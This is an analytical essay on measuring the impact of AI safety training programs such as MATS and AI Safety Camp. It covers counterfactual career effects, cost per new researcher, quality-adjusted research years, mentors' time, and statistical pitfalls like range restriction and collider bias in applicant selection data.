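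MATS asked alumni whether it had made anything worse, which few programs do. Many said no, but one thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, and another said the program had made them feel out of place in the field and slowed their involvement. The 78% figure can't include cases like these, which an estimate of net impact should subtract.

A better survey would ask alumni to estimate the probability that they would be working in AI safety now without the program, and the date they would have started. If 40 fellows gave an average probability of 60%, the program could claim to have added 16 people to the field. These answers would still be guesses, and no program has published a comparison of such guesses with what rejected applicants went on to do.

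Thomas-Walters draws a more skeptical conclusion from the same MATS survey, arguing that the 30% of alumni who said they would have come without a stipend were probably motivated enough to enter the field on their own. That is plausible, but these alumni already knew what MATS had done for them when they answered, and a motivated person without a mentor may still take years to get in.

### Tracing careers: Arb's assessment

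Alternatively, someone else can examine each participant's record and judge whether the program changed it. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024) is the main attempt to do this for an AI safety program.

Holton and Yagudin looked up the publications of 101 people from the camp's fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Of those people, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. Holton and Yagudin then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might have gone into safety research anyway. That left eight who had plausibly changed career direction.

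They also surveyed participants from every edition and received 24 answers. Four respondents called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

| Measure | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First published after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Plausibly changed course | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
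| The same four, if nobody who ignored the survey was converted | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton, the lead author, considered 7.9% the most reasonable of these figures and estimated with 70% confidence that a future camp would convert 5% to 10% of its participants.

The estimate of 5% to 10% is too narrow. With only eight cases among 101 people, chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%, and even at Holton's lower level of confidence, the interval is about 6% to 11%. The estimate therefore leaves almost no room for mistakes in deciding who changed course, which was the hardest part of the exercise.

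### The missing base rate

Holton and Yagudin don't know how many similar people start publishing without a camp. They acknowledge that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some who seem to change course afterwards may not have needed it. If five in every 101 similar people would have done the same in those years without the camp, it converted three people instead of eight, and each one cost 2.7 times as much; if eight would have, the camp converted nobody.

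Removing experienced researchers doesn't solve this. A mathematics student might discover AI safety, join the camp and publish a paper two years later. That student had no AI research experience beforehand, so they wouldn't be removed even if the camp made no difference.

The method also misses people. A software engineer at Google attended the camp and later joined a safety team at OpenAI, though Holton and Yagudin thought the camp had probably played a smaller part in that move. The method would also exclude people who went into policy or founded organizations without publishing, and anyone whose only paper continued their camp project. The true number could therefore be above or below eight, though it is probably not zero. Holton had expected to find hardly anyone whose path had really changed, and was surprised by several clear examples.

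In the same month, Chris Clay, who had compiled more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, publicly asked for someone to work out what share would have entered the field anyway. As far as Thomas-Walters could tell in 2026, nobody had done this.

### From a conversion rate to a price

To estimate the cost of a new researcher, Holton and Yagudin divided the camp's yearly budget by the number of people it would convert:

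cost per new researcher = yearly budget / (participants × conversion rate)

They assumed 100 participants a year and used the lowest and highest budgets that the organizers had proposed.

| Yearly budget | If 10% convert | If 5% convert |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The assessment's summary gives only the two middle figures, $12,000 and $30,000, which the organizers used when raising money. With the 95% interval for the conversion rate, the full range would be $4,000 to $75,000.

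Most of the spread comes from the budget. The calculation assumes that a cheap camp design and an expensive one have the same conversion rate, so the cheap camp has to come out five times better per dollar. In its funding case for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp says it could run 35 projects for $70,000. For $300,000, it could run 40 projects with more than 150 people and pay stipends of $1,000 to $1,500.

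If stipends have no effect on who enters the field, the additional $230,000 pays for about 19 more participants and one or two more researchers, at $120,000 to $245,000 per researcher. If stipends allow people without savings to do serious research for the first time, the money could be well spent. Settling this would require an estimate of conversion with and without stipends, which Arb's average cost does not provide.

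Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which by their rough calculation spent $80,000 a year supporting a safety researcher and $53,000 a year supporting someone still learning. The camp looked cheap compared with either. But in the comments, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that creating researchers and paying them are not really alternatives, because new researchers need a salary. Unless a company, university or government pays that salary, a donor who spends $30,000 to produce a researcher must then find $80,000 a year to support them. More researchers help little if the field mainly lacks money, and Holton and Yagudin left open whether it does.

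### Who paid for the assessment?

AI Safety Camp's organizers paid Arb $10,000 from separate funding for the assessment. Arb's two directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. According to Arb, Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organizers could comment on a draft.

The evidence also includes the other director, Gavin Leech, whom Holton and Yagudin describe as typical of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. They first count four such respondents but count five when they discuss Leech, which raises the share from 17% to 21% in a sample of 24.

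These conflicts don't seem to have kept bad news out of the assessment, since it includes both the 1.6% and the $60,000. They are more of a concern for judgments that readers can't check, such as which eight of the 21 plausibly changed course. Thomas-Walters nevertheless found that the camp was the only one of the 17 programs to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd replied that the camp had a particular reason to do so, because its fundraising was going badly. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had never published the results.

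### Conversion or acceleration?

Holton and Yagudin counted only conversion because they thought a short, introductory camp was unlikely to change much else. Kidd argued that this would be the wrong measure for MATS, which believes that much of its impact comes from acceleration. MATS strongly recommends that applicants first take an introductory course in AI safety, so most are already heading towards work in the field. Kidd suggested that without MATS, they would apply for grants, move to a city with many safety researchers and email potential mentors in the hope of a reply.

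Ignoring acceleration can leave out much of a fellowship's impact. Suppose we count only research done in the next ten years. Each person converted now adds ten years of research, and each person who starts six months early adds half a year. A fellowship that converts two people and accelerates 20 adds 30 years, and counting only conversions would miss a third of that.

The same program can produce both conversion and acceleration. Arb assessed AI Safety Camp only for conversion, but the camp's funding case includes an example of acceleration. Ariel Gil, whose work at AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, guessed that without the camp they would have started working full-time in the field at least a year later.

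Evidence of acceleration is no better than evidence of conversion. MATS's figures of 10% and 14% are alumni's own estimates, and they concern publications rather than careers. In reply to Thomas-Walters, Kidd argued that the best applicants would take a permanent job if they could get one, so their presence at MATS shows that they had nowhere better to go. Their presence does show that they preferred MATS to their other options at the time, but not how long they would have waited for a better one. Some may also have turned down a decent job because a fellowship seemed likely to lead to something more interesting. Thomas-Walters pointed out that the time until someone's first safety job is easy to observe, so acceleration could be simpler to measure than conversion once a program has a comparison group.

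People also disagree about the strongest participants. Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs training courses in AI safety, wrote that a class of 15 exists mainly for its best three members, who often have more impact than the other 12 together. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both can be right, since six months of an exceptional researcher's time may be worth more than several years of an average one's, but a program that takes credit for the exceptional researcher's entire career greatly overstates its impact.

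### Sharing the credit

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, appears in the records of two programs. MATS quotes an Apollo founder who wrote that Apollo would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp counts two Apollo founders and four Apollo employees among its alumni, and respondents to Arb's survey listed Apollo among the projects they had pursued with people from the camp.

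Both claims may be true, because many people attend several programs. One commenter on Arb's assessment left a job to do the camp and started spending time with the open research group EleutherAI because the camp's mentors did. The commenter also took an introductory course during this time, went to MATS and then lived on research grants. If each step was necessary, each program can truthfully claim full credit for the career.

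Kidd raised this problem and mentioned the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing credit for a joint result. The invented figures below give one person's chance of becoming a safety researcher after different combinations of a camp and a fellowship.

| Attended | Chance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Camp only | 20% |
| Fellowship only | 40% |
| Both | 70% |

For someone who attended both the camp and the fellowship, removing the camp would lower the chance from 70% to 40%, so the camp's estimated impact is 30 percentage points. Removing the fellowship would lower it to 20%, so the fellowship's estimated impact is 50 points. These estimates add up to 80 points, although the two programs together raised the chance by only 60.

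The Shapley value averages what each program adds over every order in which they could join. The camp adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 20. The fellowship adds 30 or 50, an average of 40. The shares now add up to 60. But a funder deciding whether to close the camp should still use 30, because that is what would be lost if the fellowship continued without it. Shapley values prevent double counting when adding up a whole field's achievements, but they are a poor guide to any single grant.

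Kidd's own suggestion was to treat the programs as stages in a pipeline. Funders would judge each program by how well it moves people to the next stage, and give the most money to the stage holding the others back. Holton agreed with this model. An organizer of AI Safety Camp rejected it because participants arrive at every point in their careers, some return for a second camp, and one of the previous year's project leaders had joined another leader's team. The organizer saw that last move as a way of lending expertise, whereas in a pipeline it would look like a step backwards.

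The organizer is probably right about people's careers, but abandoning the pipeline makes the camp harder to evaluate. A funder can count how many participants go on to MATS, but there is no obvious way to measure helping people "at different points". The count is also flawed, because some of those participants would have got into MATS without the camp.

The organizer hoped that Arb would work out how much credit each program deserved by asking people who had attended more than one, and said the answers would be in a second report. Arb does not appear to have published that report. The camp's later funding case relies on testimonials, grants and lists of jobs, and Thomas-Walters discusses only the first assessment.

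### Would someone else have got the job?

Even a real conversion may add nobody to the field, if the graduate takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken. Thomas-Walters considers this second counterfactual as important as the first and found no program that had published anything on it. It may matter more now than when Arb did its work, because research programs will produce an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, according to Weronika Żurek's review of the field's talent shortages. Żurek thought the field was short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers rather than program graduates.

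Grants have the same problem. One commenter on Arb's assessment explained that when a fund has money for ten projects and a new researcher proposes the third best, the fund drops the project that was tenth. The gain is the difference in value between those two projects, which could be large or small.

This objection doesn't apply to all of a program's benefits. A graduate who founds an organization creates jobs instead of filling one. Employers may also save time by looking first at people a competitive fellowship has already selected. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers who else was on their final list and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. That would take one question per job, and hiring managers have less reason than alumni to flatter the program.

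### Quality-adjusted research years

Funders need a common unit to compare a program that converts a few people with one that accelerates many. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done today by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at the peak of their productivity. The work must be on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is research on making AI systems hard to fool.

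The model converts all other work into this unit. An hour of a professor's research counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of a doctoral student's or engineer's counts as a tenth of one. For each participant, the model multiplies these factors together and adds up the result over 60 years:

QARYs = research time × role × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI

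A program's benefit is the total QARYs with the program minus the total without it, so the counterfactual is an input that the modelers supply. In the Center's introductory example, a program spends $100,000 on 100 researchers, giving each a 1% chance of moving from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness for 60 years. That is 0.6 QARYs each, 60 in total, and 600 per $1 million. If the chance were 0.1%, the estimate would be 60 per $1 million.

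According to the model, a social event at a machine learning conference, which cost $5,200, generated 150 QARYs. The event cost about $15 per guest, so the estimate works out to more than 0.4 of a research year for each guest. This is surprisingly high, because the organizers tried to count everyone who stayed longer than five minutes. The Center based its estimate of the change in guests' research on the beliefs of people who run such programs. In a footnote, it called this method not robust and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control population.

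The value placed on future research matters just as much. When the Center adjusted for productivity, people leaving AI and the lower value of later work, its estimates for all three real programs fell by a factor of about 14.

In the comments on Arb's assessment, Holton tried to express AI Safety Camp's results in the same unit. Holton assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and produces ten QARYs, or 333 QARYs per $1 million. A commenter objected that the Center discounts research by 20% a year, so even an endless career is worth only five years of work today. The commenter also said that engineers count for a tenth as much as scientists. Holton accepted both points and revised the estimate to about 75, adding that a three-year delay before people start would halve it.

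| Assumption added at each step | QARYs per researcher | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of research at full value | 10 | 333 |
| Each year worth 20% less than the one before | 4.5 | 150 |
| Half become scientists and the rest count for nothing | 2.25 | 75 |
| Research starts after three years | 1.15 | 38 |

The last row still assumes a cost of $30,000 per researcher. Across Arb's full range of $6,000 to $60,000, its figure ranges from 19 to about 190. The Center estimates 170 per $1 million for paying a talented scientist to do safety research for a year, so the camp could be anywhere from nine times worse to slightly better. The Center also assumed that this scientist works on a subject ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. If the camp's alumni did too, all the camp's figures would be ten times higher.

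Holton was initially somewhat reassured that 333 seemed close to the Center's estimate for MLSS, its summer course for undergraduates, but the Center's final figure for that course was 19.

The model's totals are unreliable, but it helps clarify the argument about acceleration. Without a discount, starting a ten-year research career one year early is worth a tenth as much as converting someone. With a discount of 20% a year, it is worth about 22% as much, because the year gained is the earliest and so is discounted least. People who think safety research is urgent should therefore care more about acceleration, which is consistent with MATS's position.

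### The research that mentors give up

These cost estimates exclude the time of people the program doesn't pay. MATS's mentors are volunteers, and in winter 2023-24, 74% of those who answered its survey said that mentoring had taken time from their existing research projects. 95% said that taking on one more scholar would have meant less progress on their own work. Some would otherwise have mentored for another program, so that program's participants lost some mentoring.

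Scholars reported an average of three hours of contact with a mentor each week. For 63 scholars over ten weeks, that is about 1,900 hours, or nearly one year of full-time research. Joint meetings would lower the true figure, and time spent reading drafts and choosing applicants would raise it.

The Center's weights can be used to estimate roughly what those hours were worth. If the scholars worked 40 hours a week, they did 12.6 years of research in total, or about 1.3 QARYs at the rate for doctoral students, before any other adjustments. The mentors gave up about 0.9 QARYs if they count as ordinary scientists, and more than nine if they count as professors. By this estimate, the scholars' research during the program may not make up for the research their mentors would have done, so most of the case for MATS has to rest on what happens afterwards.

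The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because many scholars work on their mentor's own research, which benefits the mentor. Mentors may also become better at leading research. Kidd argued that the field's greatest shortage is of people who can lead research, and that Arb's assessment was wrong to leave them out. Holton replied that the assessment had treated effects it couldn't measure as negligible, to keep the estimate conservative. Leaving out benefits does keep an estimate conservative, but leaving out mentors' time inflates it.

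AI Safety Camp avoids much of this cost by accepting less experienced project leaders, whose time is less scarce, but its participants' time also has value. If 100 people each give ten hours a week for three months, they contribute about 6.5 years of work. At $60,000 a year, Holton and Yagudin's figure for a junior independent researcher's pay, that would be worth about $390,000, more than the largest budget in their calculation. The real cost is lower, though not zero, because some of those hours come out of evenings and weekends and participants learn from them.

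Counting mentors' time also changes the case for some design choices. MATS believed it had gained about 18 scholars by cutting its stipend. Those scholars would have needed around 540 hours from their mentors in total, at three hours a week each, but MATS did not count those hours when it compared the higher and lower stipends.

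## How does selecting applicants distort what the data show?

A program sees how people perform as fellows only if it admits them. MATS knows how thousands of rejected applicants did on its forms and tests, but not how they would have done in the program. This makes it hard to evaluate the selection process.

### The coding test

In cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, many MATS applicants took a coding test from the company CodeSignal. The May 2026 analysis of MATS data compares their scores with whether they got in and, for those who did, with the mentor composite, which mostly reflects a mentor's overall opinion of a fellow.

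The analysis uses the area under the curve (AUC) for admission. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a test on which every admitted applicant scored higher than every rejected one. The analysis uses an ordinary rank correlation for mentors' ratings.

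| Cohort | Applicants with a score | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with mentor composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0, winter 2024-25 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0, summer 2025 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0, winter 2026 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

Doing well on the test seems to have helped applicants get in without predicting who would do well in the program. The overview of the MATS analysis lists this among its most robust findings, mainly because the pattern appeared in three cohorts, and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation, but MATS used the test to select all three cohorts, so a distortion caused by selection would also appear in all three.

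The data also have two smaller problems. The analysis scores anyone flagged for cheating as 0, and MATS had good reason to reject those people whatever their coding ability, so part of the AUC may reflect cheating. Between a quarter and a third of the fellows whom mentors rated have no test score.

Each correlation is also imprecise. To find a 95% confidence interval, statisticians convert the correlation r to a different scale, add and subtract a margin that depends on the number of people n, and convert the results back:

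z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For cohort 9.0, r is 0.022 and n is 71, so z is 0.022 and the margin is 0.24. Converting back gives an interval of −0.21 to 0.25, so better coders in that cohort could get moderately better or worse ratings. Combining the three cohorts gives a correlation of −0.09 and an interval of about −0.23 to 0.05. A strong positive relationship is therefore very unlikely among the fellows MATS admitted. But MATS uses the test to choose among applicants, so the relationship among applicants can be quite different.

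### Range restriction

One distortion is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when the data include only people who scored within a narrow range. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) illustrates this with 5,000 cases in which a predictor and a measure of performance correlate at 0.60. Removing the people with low predictor scores lowers the correlation but doesn't change the slope of the line through the data, so each additional point on the predictor still goes with the same average gain in performance. The correlation falls because the predictor now varies less, while everything else that affects performance varies as much as before.

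If a program selected people on the test alone, it could estimate the correlation among all applicants with a standard formula, given in RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection*:

R = rS / (s√(1 − r² + r²S²/s²))

Here r is the correlation among the people admitted, s is the standard deviation of their test scores (a measure of how spread out they are), S is the standard deviation among all applicants, and R is the estimated correlation among all applicants. With r = 0.20, S = 100 and s = 50:

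R = (0.20 × 100) / (50 × √(1 − 0.04 + 0.16)) = 0.38

One example comes from MATS's cohort 10.0, in summer 2026. MATS gave each applicant to its empirical track an overall application score and used it to decide whose applications mentors would see. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that this score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting which of 1,683 applicants at least one group of mentors would rank, but 0.68 among the 791 whose applications reached mentors. Part of the drop arises simply because mentors could not rank people whose applications they never saw, so in the larger group the score was partly predicting a result it had helped bring about.

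Range restriction alone can't explain the coding test's negative correlation, because correcting for it never turns a negative correlation into a positive one. With the standard deviations above, the formula would change the −0.18 for cohort 8.0 to −0.35, which would mean that weak coders make markedly better researchers. Selection is also unlikely to have halved the spread of scores at MATS. If scores follow a bell curve, AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 imply that the spread among admitted applicants was only about 6% to 13% smaller than among all applicants.

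The formula doesn't fit MATS because MATS never chose people on the coding test alone. It also considered their research experience, publications and motivation, and selecting on several qualities at once can distort a correlation in ways besides weakening it.

### Selecting on two traits

Imagine 100 applicants whom a program scores from 1 to 5 on coding and from 1 to 5 on research judgment. There are four people with each of the 25 possible pairs of scores, so the two skills are unrelated. Both skills help in the program, but judgment counts double:

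performance = coding + 2 × judgment

The organizers don't know this. They add the two scores together and admit the 24 people with a total of at least 8.

| Coding | Judgment | People admitted | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 15 |

Among all 100 applicants, coding has a correlation of 0.45 with performance. Among the 24 admitted, the correlation is zero, and average performance is 13 whether someone scored 3, 4 or 5 for coding. People with a 3 for coding needed a 5 for judgment to get in, while people with a 5 for coding needed only a 3 for judgment. As a result, coding and judgment, which were unrelated among applicants, have a correlation of −0.5 among those admitted, and the weaker coders' better judgment hides the benefit of coding. Statisticians call this collider bias or Berkson's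 paradox.

The effect can be larger when selection is stricter. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* gives an example in which a program selects the top 20% of 1,000 applicants, ranked by the sum of two traits. The traits are unrelated among the applicants but have a correlation of −0.71 among those selected.

An analyst who saw data on only the 24 people admitted might tell the organizers to stop testing coding. If they then chose 24 people on judgment alone, average performance would fall from 13 to 12.7. If they kept the test but gave judgment twice the weight, the average would rise to 13.2. The correlation of zero among the people admitted was a sign that coding had too much weight, though it still deserved some.

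### How much could selection hide at MATS?

There is some evidence of this kind of trade-off at MATS. Coding scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of mission alignment in cohorts 7.0 (−0.29), 8.0 (−0.33) and 9.0 (−0.14). Together, these give a correlation of about −0.25, with an interval of −0.38 to −0.11, although the MATS analysis describes the correlations with individual ratings as small and inconsistent. This pattern would appear if MATS accepted some excellent coders despite doubts about their commitment, and some very committed people despite ordinary coding.

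Coding skill and motivation would also be negatively related among admitted applicants if good coders cared less about AI safety. MATS could test this explanation with data it already has, because reviewers scored applicants' motivation in cohort 9.0. If coding skill and motivation are unrelated among all applicants but negatively related among those admitted, selection is the cause.

How much selection hides depends on how well MATS judged applicants overall. The AUCs show roughly how closely that judgment followed the coding test, but nobody knows how closely it followed later performance. The table makes three different assumptions about how closely it did, and shows what the correlation between the test and mentors' ratings would be among all applicants under each. The calculation again assumes bell-shaped scores.

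| Cohort | Correlation among fellows | If MATS's judgment had no correlation with later ratings | If it had a correlation of 0.3 | If it had a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 8.0 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| 9.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The better MATS is at choosing fellows, the more its selection obscures how well the test predicts mentors' ratings. Even in the last column, though, the three cohorts average only about 0.1, which is evidence against the test being a strong predictor. The data can't distinguish a useless test from a slightly useful one, especially since chance could move each of these figures by about 0.2 in either direction. A slightly useful test can be worth keeping when a program has about 2,200 applicants for 120 places.

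The analysis does address this problem for cohort 10.0, in which 87 applicants took a five-hour research engineering work test that Anthropic and OpenAI used for their joint group of mentors. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.15 between the coding test and this work test, with an interval of −0.08 to 0.36. It warns of "severe range restriction" because all 87 had already passed several stages of selection, and notes that correlations in the whole applicant pool would be expected to be higher. The fellows in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 had passed every stage, but the analysis doesn't apply the warning to them. Its overview even cites the work test as further evidence that the coding test predicts nothing.

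### Letting people in on the test alone

A more direct approach is to follow applicants who advance because of the test. For cohort 10.0, MATS sent mentors 14 applicants who had not passed the usual review but whose coding scores were in the top 10%. Mentors ranked five of them (36%), but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* concludes from this comparison that the coding route added clear value.

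This comparison is too favorable. The 14 strong coders had an average application score of 2.55, against 0.06 for the comparison group. Mentors ranked 19% of all the empirical applicants who reached them, and those applicants averaged 2.46, slightly below the strong coders. With only 14 strong coders, the true share that mentors would rank could be anywhere from 16% to 61%, so they may have done no better than empirical applicants overall. In the same cohort, *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the coding test to the application score hardly improved predictions of whom mentors would rank, raising the AUC from 0.68 to 0.69. Both results show only whom mentors wanted, and mentors' choices may be wrong.

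Following the careers of rejected applicants would not solve the problem, because rejection changes what happens to people, so their later careers don't show how they would have done if admitted. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this point about graduate school in 1975, in a passage Khan quotes in *GRE utility for graduate school and conditioning on the dependent variable*. Dawes proposed admitting some applicants without using the usual criteria, preferably at random.

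In a milder version of this, MATS could give one cohort's applicants the coding test but hide the scores from everyone involved in selection until it had made its offers. Weak coders with otherwise strong applications would then get in without needing to be exceptional in other ways, and their ratings would show whether weak coding held them back. The drawback is that some of them might struggle.

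MATS still uses coding tests. It says applicants to the empirical track for the winter 2027 cohort may have to take one that lasts three to five hours. If 900 people took a four-hour test, they would spend a total of 3,600 hours on it, nearly two years of full-time work, so it would be worth knowing whether the test helps.

### How much can an application predict?

The same MATS analysis also measures how well all the information in an application, taken together, predicts mentors' ratings. It uses R², the share of the variation in ratings that a set of features accounts for when they are weighted to fit the data best. R² was 0.08 for cohort 7.0, 0.34 for 8.0 and 0.26 for 9.0. The text of the analysis gives the share explained by application features as less than 25%, but its table shows higher values for the last two cohorts.

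Much of this would appear even if the features were worthless. With enough features and few enough people, a computer can always find weights that happen to fit. If k features have nothing to do with the ratings of n fellows, the R² will still average k / (n − 1). Adjusted R² removes this chance component:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

The analysis appears to use five features for cohort 7.0: the coding score, education, and three counts of the applicant's skills by level of experience. For the later cohorts, it adds reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

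| Cohort | Fellows | Features | R² | R² expected by chance | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

In cohort 7.0, the features did no better than random numbers. In 9.0, useless features would produce an R² this high about one time in ten. Only the result for 8.0 is clearly better than chance. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, a summary of this part of the analysis, lists 37 fellows for 7.0 and 58 for 8.0. If those figures are right, chance explains even more of the results.

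The results are easier to interpret with fewer features. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares the four reviewers' scores with three skill counts that a language model extracted from applicants' materials. The reviewers' scores had an R² of 0.16 in cohort 8.0 and 0.18 in cohort 9.0, compared with 0.05 and 0.06 for the skill counts. After adjustment, the reviewers' scores explain about 12% of the variation in both cohorts, and the counts about 1%. Explaining 12% is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35, so the human reviewers seem to have picked up something that mentors later saw too. The comparison doesn't show that automated review is worse in general, because the full system MATS used in cohort 10.0 also combined such evidence into scores for research and technical skill.

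These numbers understate how useful applications are, because they cover only admitted applicants and because errors in mentors' ratings weaken any correlation with those ratings.

The analysis concludes that MATS can at best identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed, and that fine distinctions among the best are mostly guesswork. The second claim may well be right. But if selection mainly helps by screening out weak applicants, data on admitted fellows would show little of that benefit, since they include hardly any weak applicants. The coding test might be screening out weak applicants in this way.

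Chance is also a problem for predictions of publication. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for application features. According to the paper, these are probably optimistic because the predictions were tested on the same fellows used to make them. The paper describes the samples as 50 to 80 people, but the figure for cohort 8.0 is based on only 21.

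### Yale's interview scores

A student group at Yale acted on a similar finding. It ran an introductory fellowship on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The organizers interviewed applicants, scored them on several qualities and admitted about 15 each time. They noticed that some people who had barely got in became very involved. So they ranked the fellows in each cohort by later engagement, from dropping out to becoming the student group's president, and compared this ranking with the interview scores.

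| Fellowship | Applicants interviewed | Correlation with engagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Fall 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The organizers withdrew their earlier advice that other groups should be selective, and decided to accept everyone above a basic standard.

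Commenters objected that the organizers had looked only at people with high scores. One compared this with professional basketball, where taller players don't earn much more than shorter ones. Teams are still right to look for tall players, because a shorter player reaches that level only by being exceptional at something else.

The organizers replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed for both spring groups, so selection could not have distorted those results much. This is a fair answer, and a better one than MATS could give, since MATS admits about one applicant in 18. But about 15 people are too few to show anything, as can be seen from the intervals for those two groups. Another commenter pointed out that a strong positive relationship could still exist.

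The organizers also could not follow up with the people they had rejected. They knew of only about three who had later become involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. Rejection may have discouraged the others, and the fellowship itself may make people more engaged.

Yale's decision was reasonable, even though the data could not show that the scores were useless. Interviews took time, six former fellows had volunteered to lead discussions, and the group had room for up to 30 people. When organizers can easily add places, they can require evidence that a selection method works before they turn anyone away. MATS would still have to reject more than 2,000 people if it dropped the coding test, and would have to rely more on other criteria that are no better tested.

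### Does a larger study escape the problem?

*Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) used far more data. American MD-PhD programs train doctors to be researchers and, like MATS, want to pick people who will stay in research. The study covered 4,659 graduates of 80 programs, and 593 people who had graduated from or withdrawn from the programs at the University of Pennsylvania and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine.

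Brass and colleagues tested whether college grades, medical admission test scores, years between college and the program, and other characteristics predicted how long people took to finish, what kind of job they got and how much of their time they spent on research. For the smaller group, they could also include the admissions committee's overall score as a predictor, and publications and withdrawals as outcomes. None of the measures predicted these outcomes, alone or combined, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths of grades or test scores.

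A sample this large makes chance a minor problem. Selection is also milder than at MATS, since about 1,800 people apply to these programs each year and 700 enroll. In 2022, applicants' grades averaged 3.68 out of 4, and those of the people who enrolled averaged 3.82. Range restriction alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Compensation between traits is harder to rule out. The graduates' grades went as low as 2.09, and anyone admitted with grades that low presumably had something remarkable in the rest of their application. Comparing the top and bottom fifths doesn't help, because people in the bottom fifth are the most likely to have had other strengths. The national data also exclude people who dropped out. Brass and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only people who had been admitted, and that the committee's scores for these people may have covered too narrow a range.

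Their definition of failure also matters. They called a prediction acceptable only if its AUC was at least 0.70. That standard makes sense for predicting what one person will do, but a weaker measure can still improve the average quality of a large intake. In the MATS analysis, the coding test's AUC of 0.61 for predicting whether mentors would rank an applicant in cohort 10.0 counts as a modest success.

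The study is good evidence that grades do little to predict which admitted people will become researchers. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if programs ignored grades in admissions. Brass and colleagues have a separate reason for relying less on grades, which is that grades and test scores tend to favor applicants from wealthier families. That argument doesn't depend on data about rejected applicants.

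### Does the MATS extension help fellows publish?

Programs also select people after admitting them. MATS fellows who stay for the extension publish more often than those who leave after the main phase. The table shows each group's publication counts from the MATS analysis.

| Cohort | Published, main phase only | Published, with extension | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, winter 2023-24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 22 |
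| 6, summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 |
| 7, winter 2024-25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 10 |
| 8, summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 15 |

Only the sixth cohort's gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. Combining all four cohorts gives a gap of about 22 points, with an interval of 11 to 32, so fellows who stay do publish more often.

Because MATS chooses who stays for the extension, fellows' results alone don't show that it works or that MATS should offer it to everyone. The extension could help, since ten weeks is a short time in which to finish a paper, and it provides money, an office and continued supervision. But according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows need a strong research project and their mentor's endorsement to get in, and about 80% of those who apply are accepted. After cohort 5.0, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants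 for the extension. They also had to find their own funding, so grantmakers had usually judged their plans too. A strong project with an enthusiastic mentor is more likely to become a paper with or without an extension.

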